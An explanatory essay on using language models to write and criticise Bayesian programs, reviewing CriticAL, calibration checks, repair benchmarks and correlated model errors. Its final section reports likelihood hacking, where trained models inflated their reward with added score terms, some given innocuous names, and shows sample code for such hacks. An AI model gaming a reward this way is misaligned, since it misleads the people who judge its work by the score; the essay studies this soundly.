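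A significant p-value makes a critique credible, but revising the model also requires knowing what to change. On the simulated radon data, CriticAL wrote twenty critiques, five of which passed a significance threshold of 0.01. Four correctly identified that radon varied by floor. The fifth correctly stated that the model did not reproduce the range of radon values but did not indicate why, and the language model revising the program responded by adding columns indiscriminately.

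### False alarms and missed faults

Li and colleagues then measured how often CriticAL was right. To measure false alarms, they simulated data from a model and had CriticAL check that same model against the data. To measure how often it found real faults, they had it check models that were wrong in a known way, such as a Poisson model of negative binomial counts, or a normal model of data with more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. They used six setups, with twenty new datasets for each.

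CriticAL found more of the real faults than a check of the mean and variance did, at every rate of false alarms. This baseline is easy to beat because fitting a normal distribution matches its mean and variance to the data, so those statistics could hardly reveal the extreme values. CriticAL proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. If half of the six setups used the true model, this result comes from 60 datasets, where a 5% threshold should produce about three false alarms. That many datasets are enough to rule out a critic that constantly complains about good models, but too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 3% or 8% rate.

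### What people and language models thought of the critiques

The next experiment used 36 pairs of real datasets and published programs, from the same public collection as BoxLM's eight schools and dugongs datasets. Three doctoral students with expertise in statistics compared CriticAL's critiques with those of a plain language-model critic on ten of the pairs, without knowing which critic wrote which critique. They judged which critique was more transparent, more useful for revising the model, and better tailored to the model and dataset. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the same comparisons on a larger scale.

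The language models chose CriticAL about 97% of the time for transparency, 98% for tailoring and 76% for usefulness. Their choices matched the students' completely on the first two criteria. On usefulness, GPT-4o's choices matched the students' 80% of the time and Claude's 90%.

The high score for transparency is not surprising, since CriticAL's critiques rest on code that anyone can run. One student wrote, "I liked seeing code I could immediately run and check". Usefulness is the harder test, and the preference was weaker and the judges less reliable on that criterion. None of the three criteria covered whether the critique was correct.

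### Revising the experts' programs

Li and colleagues also had a language model revise the published programs in response to CriticAL's critiques. The best revision's held-out log score was more than two standard errors above the original's in 82% of cases and more than two below it in 6%. They then compared CriticAL with a critic that received only the program, with no test results or column descriptions. CriticAL did better by more than two standard errors in 53% of cases and worse by more than two in 29%.

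These percentages probably describe 17 programs rather than 36, since they all match whole numbers out of 17. CriticAL would then have beaten the originals 14 times and lost once. Against the critic without data, it would have won nine times and lost five. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that the tests added much to what a language model can find by reading the program.

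The procedure also favoured the revisions. For each program, Li and colleagues took up to five of the most significant statistics, had the language model attempt three revisions for each, and reported the best result. They set the significance threshold at a corrected p-value of 0.15 after looking at how the p-values were spread. If fifteen independent revisions were all as good as the original, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one appeared better by two standard errors. Real revisions of the same program resemble each other, which lowers this figure. Selection alone therefore can't explain 14 wins out of 17, but it probably makes the improvements look larger than they are.

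Some of the original models were also easy to improve. One predicts children's test scores only from whether their mothers finished high school, although the dataset includes the mothers' IQ scores. Ten of the 36 pairs use the same radon data, and eight of those ten are four models, each written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The 36 pairs therefore cover fewer than 36 separate problems.

Some critiques did not lead to a better program. In one case, CriticAL found a real discrepancy and the language model's revision used a suitable distribution to fix it, but the code contained an error. In another, a model of mesquite bushes could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. CriticAL did not give good advice about transforming the data, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it did not receive the data or the predictions.

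### Using the data twice

Xiao-Li Meng showed in 1994 that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5, rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1, even when the model is true. This happens because the check uses the same data that the model was fitted to.

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, gives an extreme case with a single observation y:

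y ~ Normal(θ, 1), θ ~ Normal(0, 100²)

The prior for θ is so wide that the posterior centres almost exactly on the observation, at 0.9999y. The prediction for a new observation has the same centre and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The real observation is only 0.0001y away from that centre, which gives

p = Φ(−0.0001y / 1.41) ≈ Φ(−y / 14,000)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. An observation of 500 is five standard deviations from what the prior predicts, but its p-value is 0.486.

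Gelman considers this the right answer because the fitted model predicts well despite its wrong prior, and he wants a check to fail only when the fitted model's predictions do. In his second example, the check misses a real problem. A dataset should have 1,000 values, but 990 are missing and the model fills them in. A check on the skewness of all 1,000 will almost never fail, even if the ten real values are clearly skewed, because it mostly compares the model's output with itself. He concludes that whether the clustering matters depends on what the model is for. He also notes that the phrase "double use" is disputed, because the p-value is a valid probability statement about the next dataset, however it is distributed over repeated studies.

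For CriticAL, this mainly makes the checks lenient. A very small p-value is still good evidence of a fault, but a moderate one is weak evidence that the model is sound. Leniency is not guaranteed, however, because Meng proved only that the false alarm rate at a threshold α, averaged over the prior, can't exceed 2α. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) proves that some posterior predictive p-values reach that limit.

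One remedy is to calibrate the p-value. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, propose simulating many datasets from the model, running the whole check on each one, and finding where the p-value from the real data falls among the simulated p-values. This restores the p-value's uniform distribution, but every simulated dataset needs its own fit. With 1,000 datasets and one minute per fit, the calibration would take about 17 hours.

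Even a calibrated check can miss faults. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes a regression example in which calibrated p-values missed the misspecification but a check on held-out data detected it. Such a check fits the model to one part of the data and computes the statistic on the rest, as Lloyd and Ghahramani did with the Automatic Statistician's models. CriticAL could do the same, but each step would have less data, which would be a serious loss with only eight schools. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) argues that the uneven distribution of the p-values also makes graphical checks hard to interpret.

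### What the critic does not think to test

Measurement seems to be worth the trouble. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models repair faulty programs. Feedback from a fixed set of measured checks led to repairs in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for a language model's review. But even a perfectly calibrated check tests only the statistic that someone chose, so if the critic never proposes a statistic that would reveal a fault, CriticAL will miss that fault.

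This is a particular concern when the same language model writes the programs and the tests. If its programs leave out a possible effect of time of day on the counts, its tests may not check for one either. CriticAL's experiments did not test this, because people had designed all the models it criticized.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the risk is real. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers. The more similar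 two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors.

Showing the critic the program may make this worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests for faulty code. Tests written after the code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before the code. CriticAL's language model also receives the program first, because it has to identify which assumptions to test.

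When a language model writes a software test, it also writes the expected result, so it can copy the program's mistake into the test. In CriticAL, however, the expected values come from simulation and the observed value comes from the data, and the language model can't alter either. A shared mistake can still leave a fault untested, but it can't turn a failed check into a pass unless the function has a bug.

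Using a different language model as the critic should help, but perhaps not much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Adding critics has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

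Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake about a false claim. It holds for any two errors, so it also applies to a proposer that overlooks a feature of the data and a critic that fails to test for it:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the proposer and the critic each miss 30% of important features. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9% of the features. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss 17%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 14%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it from 17% to 7%.

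Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing families, but their models checked complete solutions, whereas Gorbett and colleagues' models judged single statements independently. A critic that reads a program and designs tests for it does neither, so it's unclear which result applies better.

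A second opinion can be useful even when its errors are correlated with the first. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs on a million inputs. AI agents had written all the programs from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

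Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In CriticAL, the dataset and column descriptions serve a similar purpose to that specification. GPT-4V failed on the unlabelled surgical data when nothing in the prompt indicated that y counted deaths among x₀ operations. A critic from another company, given the same prompt, would have had no more reason to test for that relationship.

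## How often are models written by language models wrong, and do the checks notice?

A probabilistic program can run without errors and still describe the data badly, as the Poisson model of the help desk did. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens when a language model writes the program, and which checks detect it. They gave nine language models short descriptions of modelling tasks, and between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were misspecified, depending on the language model.

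Developers usually check code with unit tests, which are small automatic tests of whether code behaves as expected. A good unit test for a Bayesian model is hard to write because nobody knows the right posterior in advance. The unit tests in these experiments passed any program that compiled, ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. They caught none of the faulty programs, which was certain from the start because Xu and colleagues studied only faults that let a program run. The result still matters for any system that stops revising a model once its code runs.

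Reading the code does not always reveal the fault either. A competent programmer can spot a noise level fixed at 0.05, but some faults depend on the data. For example, a normal distribution is a standard choice for measurements and becomes a mistake only when the dataset contains outliers.

### The pass rule

Xu and colleagues used posterior predictive checks, sampler diagnostics, the held-out log score and simulation-based calibration, which tests whether software fits a model correctly. A program passes if it meets five conditions:

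1. It runs.
2. R-hat is below 1.05.
3. The sampler reports no more than 15 divergences.
4. For every test statistic, at least 1% of the simulated datasets lie on each side of the real value. The basic statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros.
5. The held-out log score per observation is no more than 0.15 below that of a reference program.

The reference program is the correct model for the task, which Xu and colleagues knew because they had simulated the data. A program that falls short by 0.15 gives a typical new observation about 14% less probability than the reference program.

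The Poisson model of the help desk would fail the fourth condition on the standard deviation. If the true process were negative binomial, the Poisson model would also fail the fifth, with a shortfall of about 0.4. The limits on R-hat and divergences are looser than those in Stan's guide. The rule leaves out simulation-based calibration because of how that method works.

### What simulation-based calibration tests

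Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, gave the method its present form:

1. Draw a parameter value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y using that value.
3. Fit the model to y and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than θ₀. This count is the rank of θ₀, from 0 to 99.
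5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If everything works, all the ranks are equally likely. The reason is that

p(θ₀) p(y | θ₀) = p(y) p(θ₀ | y)

The left side describes steps 1 and 2. The right side describes another way to get the same pairs, by drawing the dataset first and then drawing θ₀ from its posterior. For a given dataset, θ₀ is therefore one more posterior draw, and it is equally likely to have any rank among the other 99. Ranks that pile up at both ends mean the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, and ranks that pile up in the middle mean they are too wide.

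Simulation-based calibration is good at finding mistakes in code. Kanda and colleagues give an example in which a small language model writes `sigma=sigma**2`, putting a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. If the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 4, the program can still fit well by setting `sigma` to 2. Posterior predictive checks and the held-out score may then look normal, but anyone who reads `sigma` as the standard deviation will get the wrong answer. Simulation-based calibration exposes the mistake if someone writes the simulator separately. The estimates of `sigma` are then too low when the true value is above 1 and too high when it is below 1, so the ranks pile up at both ends.

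If the faulty program also simulates the data, however, the same mistake affects both the simulation and the fit, and the ranks don't reveal it. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) describe the method as a comparison of two implementations of one model. They also found that analysts had ranked only the parameters. A program can pass this check even if it ignores the data and returns the prior, but ranking the likelihood of the data as well reveals the fault.

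None of these versions can show that a model is wrong for the real data. For the help desk, the procedure would draw a rate, simulate fifty Poisson counts and fit a Poisson model to them. The fitting would work perfectly, but the procedure does not use the fifty real counts. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) does use the real data, but only to check that the fitting works for datasets like the observed one.

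The method also takes a lot of computation, because every repetition needs a new fit. Xu and colleagues could run it only to detect faults in small models, and never used it during repair.

### Two hundred planted errors

To measure how often the checks detect faults, Xu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one faulty program, and simulated ten datasets for each pair. The 14 kinds of fault included a wrong distribution, a missing input, a missing group structure and a prior that conflicts with the data. A false alarm occurs when a correct program fails the checks.

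| Checks | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score alone, against the reference program | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the held-out score of a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
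| The same, plus the best held-out score among standard models | 78% | 2% |
| The same, plus the held-out score of the reference program | 88% | 2% |

On this benchmark, simulation-based calibration failed faulty programs no more often than correct ones, so its results did not help tell them apart. Xu and colleagues report the same 62% and 2% for a combination that includes it. But this check had a false alarm rate of 5% by itself, and adding a check can only add alarms, so the combination's false alarm rate could not be as low as 2%. The 62% therefore seems to come from the other two checks.

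The sampler diagnostics caught few of the 20 faults because only one was mainly a sampling problem. That one was a hierarchical model written in a form that is hard to sample, and it produced an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences.

The 88% is an upper limit because it relies on having the correct program, and an analyst who had that program would not need the check. The gap is wider for faults that only the data reveal, at 93% with the reference program and 57% without any comparison. For the 78%, software fitted every model in a small standard library and used the highest held-out score as the target. Most of the correct programs in the benchmark are standard models, so the library probably contained a good substitute for many of them. The library would help less with data that need an unusual model.

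The exact thresholds mattered little. Xu and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave 1% false alarms on half of the cases. On the other half, it caught 80% of the faults with the same false alarm rate.

The choice of test statistics may matter more. For the time series, the planted fault was a model that ignored time, and the checks included autocorrelation (how strongly each value resembles earlier ones). Someone who knows the likely faults can choose statistics that reveal them, which is harder with an unfamiliar dataset.

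Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the 2% false alarm rate is a lower limit. They left out mixture models and small neural networks because the sampler failed even on the correct programs for these models, so the checks would have rejected those programs.

### Programs written from scratch

Planted faults show what the checks can detect but not how often language models make mistakes. To measure that, Xu and colleagues had each language model write programs for nine tasks, five times each. The first draft came from a short description that gave no hint about the right distribution. They then compared each program's held-out score with a reference program's score. The last column below combines the other two.

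| Language model | Programs that ran | Misspecified, of those that ran | Ran and not misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 86% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74% | 18% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 88% | 17% | 73% |
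| Gemini-3.1-pro | 100% | 24% | 76% |

(The text of the paper gives the range of programs that ran as 79% to 89%, which is narrower than the range in its own table.)

These percentages are imprecise. Claude's 15% is about six programs out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 29%. Newer language models now outperform all nine and may make fewer errors, but the table shows no steady improvement from one version to the next. GPT-5.1 did about as well as GPT-4.1. More of Gemini-3.1-pro's programs ran than Gemini-2.5-pro's, but no fewer were misspecified.

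I read the figures as evidence that a first draft of a model needs checking against the data, whoever writes it, rather than as the rate of careless mistakes. A Poisson model is a reasonable first answer to a request for a model of counts, and a statistician who had not seen the data might well give it too, though Xu and colleagues did not test any statisticians. How often the standard answer is wrong also depends on how many tasks have data that break its assumptions, and the researchers chose the tasks.

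Other kinds of statistical work have similar rates of silent error. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Under the best of four conditions, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave a wrong answer. In *CausalVerify* (2026), seven language models estimated causal effects, and 66 of the 426 analyses that ran were wrong. The strongest language models were right at least 93% of the time when their code ran.

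### Which feedback leads to a repair

Xu and colleagues next asked the language models to repair their misspecified programs, with up to three revisions each, and compared six kinds of feedback. The measured diagnostics identified the aspect of the data that the program failed to reproduce, such as its spread, without suggesting a better distribution. The reviewer was a second language model that saw the program and a summary of the data. The table gives the percentage of programs repaired under four of the six kinds of feedback.

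| Language model | No feedback | "Tests passed" | Reviewer | Measured diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 46 | 46 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 50 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 44 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 33 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
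| Gemini-3.1-pro | 100 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Pooled, seven stronger writers | 46 | 36 | 71 | 84 |

Of the other two kinds of feedback, a general checklist for Bayesian modelling led to repairs in 63% of cases, and a summary of the data with a message that the tests had passed led to repairs in 46%.

Overall, the diagnostics did better than the reviewer by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.029), but nearly all the difference comes from GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. For five of the nine language models, the two kinds of feedback did equally well. The reviewer also had less information, because it did not see how the fitted model failed. The result therefore supports measuring the fit, but does not show how well a reviewer would do with the same measurements.

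The pooled figure of 36% for "tests passed" does not match the nine rows above it, which average about 20%. Six of the nine language models repaired 12% or less after this message. Xu and colleagues also put the pool at 98 misspecified programs from seven writers, but the error rates in the previous table imply only about 93 from all nine. The pool may include runs that the tables leave out. If the rows are right, false reassurance did more harm than the pooled figure suggests.

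A separate experiment with planted faults gave a similar result. Across 228 matched attempts, the language models repaired 46% of the programs when given measured diagnostics, 36% when given no feedback and 27% when told that the tests had passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 100%, 75% and 25% respectively. Both Gemini-2.5 versions, however, did slightly better when told that the tests had passed than when given no feedback. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired nothing under any condition.

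"No feedback" is a slightly misleading name for that condition, because the prompt told the language model that its program might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version. Every program in the experiment was faulty, so a prompt that encouraged changes had an advantage. The same prompt might lead the model to spoil a correct program, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how often it would.

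Error messages seem to help a program run more than they help it give the right answer. In the Eurostat benchmark, agents that saw diagnostics for a failed program got the exact figure on the next try in 14 of 20 cases (70%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) when they generated another program without diagnostics.

### How much the repair depends on the reference program

The repair experiments use the correct program's score as a reference, both in the fifth condition of the rule that ends the loop and in judging whether the repair succeeded. The language model never sees the correct program, but it gets another attempt whenever its own program's score is too low compared with the reference, even if every posterior predictive check passes.

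Without a reference program, the loop would sometimes stop too early. Xu and colleagues did not test repair without one, so the 84% is probably too high for ordinary use. Detection fell from 88% to 78% when standard models replaced the reference program, which gives a rough idea of the loss, although those faults were planted. The comparison between kinds of feedback should be more reliable, because all of them used the same loop.

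### Faults that pass every check

Xu and colleagues list several faults that their checks tend to miss. The hardest to detect was a wrong link function (the formula that connects a model's inputs to a rate or a probability). The full set of checks caught only 26% of these errors.

A model can fit well where there are data and still fail outside that range, where someone might most want a forecast. Suppose the average number of calls is exp(1 + 0.3x) for some input x, and the data cover values of x from −1 to 1. Over that range the average rises from 2.0 to 3.7. A straight line between those two points gives 2.8 in the middle, where the true value is 2.7, and noisy counts would hardly reveal the difference. At x = 5, however, the line predicts 7 calls, while the true average is 12.

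Predictions that are too wide can also hide a fault. Suppose the data come from several groups, with a standard deviation of 2 between group averages and 4 within each group. A model that ignores the groups treats all the variation as noise, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. It reproduces the overall spread, so it passes the basic posterior predictive checks. Its held-out score is about 0.11 per observation worse than that of a model that uses the group averages, which is within the tolerance of 0.15. Yet its predictions for any one group are too wide and centred on the wrong value. In the benchmark, the checks caught a missing group structure 80% of the time.

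A third problem is that a model can fit the data well and still have the wrong causal structure. Two programs can make identical predictions from different assumptions about what causes what, and no check that compares predictions with data can tell them apart. Such checks can also miss a wrong structure that does change the predictions. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) describes an agent that added a bend to a relationship that was actually straight, and the held-out score improved.

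A check can also fail because of the sampler, even when the model is sound. R-hat may be high because the model is hard to fit, and a language model that receives this feedback might replace the model when it only needed a better algorithm.

### Checking the fitting code itself

The programs in these experiments used established software for fitting. Some models don't suit that software, for example because they have parameters that can only be whole numbers, which Stan supports poorly. Someone then has to write a sampler, and a mistake in it can produce a wrong posterior even when the model is good.

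Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI4BayesCode*, had a language model do this work. Their system splits a model into blocks of parameters and assigns each block to a ready-made sampling algorithm, so the language model writes only the parts specific to the model. The user confirms the formulas before any code exists. The finished code then goes through three stages:

1. It has to compile.
2. It has to pass more than twenty checks for common mistakes. One looks for variances and standard deviations in the wrong place, and another for parameters that the sampler never updates. A third compares the formulas for the gradient (the slope of the log posterior) with values computed automatically.
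3. It has to fit a simulated dataset with an R-hat below 1.05 and pass posterior predictive checks.

If the code fails, the language model revises it, up to five times by default. All 136 samplers in the main test passed within that limit. Zou and colleagues then compared nearly all of them with trusted implementations of the same models. They computed R-hat between one chain from each, where a value near 1 means the two samplers agree. The typical value was at most 1.01 for 135 of the 136 models.

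To see what the validation contributed, Zou and colleagues generated 80 samplers for 16 of the models with the second and third stages switched off, and applied those checks afterwards. Of the 80 samplers, 43 passed the second stage, and 28 of those passed the third. Code from this system therefore often needed revision before it met the standard, though the 52 samplers that failed did not necessarily give wrong answers, because some of the checks concern speed or documentation.

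When asked directly, without the ready-made blocks or the validation, Claude Opus 4.7 produced working samplers for 134 of the 136 models, but 23 had an R-hat of 1.01 or more. In the worst case, a small neural network, intervals that should have contained the true values 95% of the time did so 11% of the time, compared with 93% for the trusted implementation. With the newer Claude Opus 5, 7 models had an R-hat of 1.01 or more.

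Like simulation-based calibration, this validation uses simulated data, so it can't show whether a model suits the real data. It can also miss errors in the sampler. When Zou and colleagues ran their system with GPT-5.5, one sampler passed every stage and had a typical R-hat of 1.001 against the trusted version, but its 95% intervals contained the true values only 80% of the time. A sampler can have a good typical R-hat and still fail on some datasets. Zou and colleagues recommend checking a sampler against established software, where feasible, before relying on it for final conclusions, but they found no existing implementation for three of their 136 models.

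## What happens when a language model is trained to raise its model's score?

The language models in the systems described so far stayed fixed while they wrote programs. A developer could also train one for the task by reinforcement learning, in which software gives each output a numerical reward and adjusts the language model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The marginal likelihood is an appealing reward because it measures fit, penalises needless flexibility and needs no human marker. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) used it as the reward in *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis* and found that some of the resulting programs got high scores without fitting the data better.

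Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, defines as pursuing an unintended strategy that scores highly. In an early example, an AI system was supposed to win a virtual boat race but drove in circles collecting bonus items. Because of this problem, NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers who use reinforcement learning to design their training tasks carefully. Reward hacking can happen wherever a measure stands in for the real aim. Rogero also describes software that was trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia but partly learned to recognise the hospitals where pneumonia was common.

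### Probabilities that do not sum to one

A probabilistic program gives every possible dataset y a reported likelihood, Z(y). If the program describes a genuine statistical model, these likelihoods are probabilities, so

Σ Z(y) = 1

where the sum runs over all possible datasets. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Saad and colleagues required this of every program in their languages. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as breaking this rule, so that the total is anything other than one.

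Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, which is few enough to check the total by hand. A fair-coin model gives each outcome a probability of 1/8. This program adds a constant to the log likelihood of that model:

```
with pm.Model():
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=0.5, observed=flips)
    pm.Potential("bonus", np.log(100))
```

Each outcome now has a reported likelihood of 12.5, and the total is 100. The program's predictions have not changed. The table compares this program with other variants of the fair-coin program.

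| Program | Likelihood of each outcome | Total | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/8 | 1 | −2.08 |
| Fair coin, plus log 100 | 12.5 | 100 | +2.53 |
| Fair coin, plus log 4 | 1/2 | 4 | −0.69 |
| Counts every flip twice | 1/64 | 1/8 | −4.16 |
| Reads each flip before predicting it | 1 | 8 | 0 |

No probability can exceed one, so a positive log score on discrete data proves that something is wrong. A score of zero or less doesn't rule out a problem, though. The programs in the third and fifth rows score higher than the honest one without ever going above zero, and the problem shows only in the total.

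Counting the data twice lowers the score here, because squaring a number below one makes it smaller. With continuous data, counting twice can raise the score. Stan's *loo glossary* notes that probability densities can be larger than one, so an honest log score can be positive. Suppose a program predicts a length in metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement equals the prediction. The density is 3.99, with a logarithm of 1.38, and counting the measurement twice doubles this to 2.77. In centimetres, the density is 0.0399, and counting twice lowers the log score from −3.22 to −6.44. Whether the trick raises the score therefore depends on the units. For honest programs, a change of units shifts every log score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

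### Why ordinary modelling languages allow it

Samplers compare the probabilities of different parameter values, so any constant factor cancels. Stan therefore requires a model's density only up to a constant, which is often slow or impossible to compute. According to Stan's *Sampling notation*, the usual way of writing a distribution in Stan drops such constants. For fifty measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, dropping them would raise the log score by 46 and leave the posterior unchanged. Anyone who uses the score as a reward has to make Stan keep the constants.

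Both languages also let the user add any term to the log probability. The PyMC command is `pm.Potential`, and its documentation gives legitimate uses, such as keeping a parameter positive or writing a prior that the library lacks. A constant term like the log 100 above does not affect the posterior or the data simulated from it. Sampler diagnostics and posterior predictive checks would therefore give the same results for the inflated program as for the same program without the term.

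The total can also be wrong by accident, as with the truncated priors that distorted Domke's weights. Programs with inflated totals would distort the weights more, since adding log 10,000 to a program's total would give it 10,000 times its correct weight.

### Training on three coin flips

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to write PyMC programs for three simulated coin flips. In each training step, it wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts. Software estimated the log marginal likelihood of every working program and used it as the reward, capped at +20 to keep training stable.

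The training method compares each program with others written for the same prompt. If 159 programs score −2 and one scores +20, the average is −1.86. The outlier is almost 22 above average and the rest are slightly below it, so a single hack can strongly influence the next update.

Every five steps, Karwowski and colleagues took between five and ten programs and added up each program's likelihoods for all eight outcomes. They flagged a program if the logarithm of its total differed from zero by more than 0.05, which means the total was more than about 5% away from 1. In each run, they flagged one of the eight programs they checked at step 5. The table gives the counts for the two complete runs, of 29 and 28 steps.

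| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| With an added `pm.Potential` term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| With a reward above zero | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| At the cap of +20 | 5 | 12 |

Every program with a reward above +3 contained an added score term. Some of these terms had respectable names. One was labelled "regularisation", which normally means discouraging extreme parameter values, and it added

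−10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶)

where p is the probability of heads. This comes to about 138 when p is exactly 0.5. Another, called "bias_prior", added 69 when p was 0.001. Such names could mislead a person reading the code, but they are not evidence of an intention to deceive. Programmers often add terms with names like these for good reasons, and a language model trained on their code would be likely to reuse the names.

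These runs clearly show that the hack occurs, but they are weaker evidence that training made it common. Karwowski and colleagues compare the 4.6% and 3.6% with a base rate of 0.6% in seven language models without this training. Their detailed results give 11 flagged programs out of 1,400, or 0.8%, and the seven do not include the language model they trained. The base rate also comes from a rough classifier, while the figures for the training runs count every added term, harmful or not. When they checked the totals of 961 programs from six runs without safeguards, 11 failed, or 1.1%. One of the hacks they list, with a reward of +7.62, comes from step 0, so the language model could probably write such programs before training began.

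### A regression that rewards mistakes

A second experiment used continuous data and a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. It wrote Stan programs to predict y from a single input x, with eight data points for fitting and eight for testing. The reward was the average over the test points of

log Z(fitting data and one test point) − log Z(fitting data)

A fixed bonus such as log 100 appears in both terms and cancels, so a hack can raise this reward only by adding something that changes when a data point arrives.

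Training found several hacks that raised the score. A correct normal model subtracts half of each squared error from the log likelihood, but one program added the squared errors instead. A prediction that missed by 10 therefore gained 100 points, and the program's likelihood had an infinite integral over all possible values of y. The program's reward was 1,841.57, while the average program got −2.86. A person who picked programs by this score would have chosen one whose score rose as its predictions got worse.

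One of the language model's eight system prompts helped it find these tricks. The prompt included a sample program, introduced as a "compact high-score pattern", that counted the data twice. Karwowski and colleagues chose samples that would not score highly, and this one does not, but it showed the language model how to add terms to the score directly.

Even so, the hacks did not become dominant. Over 200 training steps, the share of program groups containing a hack trended slightly upward, but the trend's confidence interval included zero. The language model's output instead became repetitive, until only about 5% of its programs were distinct, and most were ordinary programs with unremarkable scores. Karwowski and colleagues could not get the training to reinforce the hacks reliably. Longer training, or a method that kept the output varied, might give a different result.

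### Three rules and a theorem

Telling an AI system not to hack its reward is unreliable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and after METR added a request not to cheat. According to Rogero, making the task harder to exploit generally works better, though developers can seldom close every loophole. Likelihood hacking is an unusually favourable case because the loophole has an exact definition, which allowed Karwowski and colleagues to design a small modelling language and prove that no program in it has a total other than one.

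The language has three rules:

1. The program must observe each data point exactly once, and cannot use it for anything else beforehand. Afterwards the data point becomes an ordinary value, so it can help to predict later ones.
2. The program cannot add free terms to the score.
3. The program cannot add two distributions together, which would give a total of two. It can mix them with weights that sum to one.

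"Exactly once" means that a program can't leave data out or count them twice. A fair-coin program that ignored the second and third flips would score −0.69 instead of −2.08.

The theorem states that every program obeying these rules has a total of exactly one, whatever the values of its other inputs. The proof works through the ways of building a program, from the smallest pieces up. A single observation contributes a proper distribution, whose total is one by definition. For two observations in sequence, the likelihood is a product, and we can add up the second factor first:

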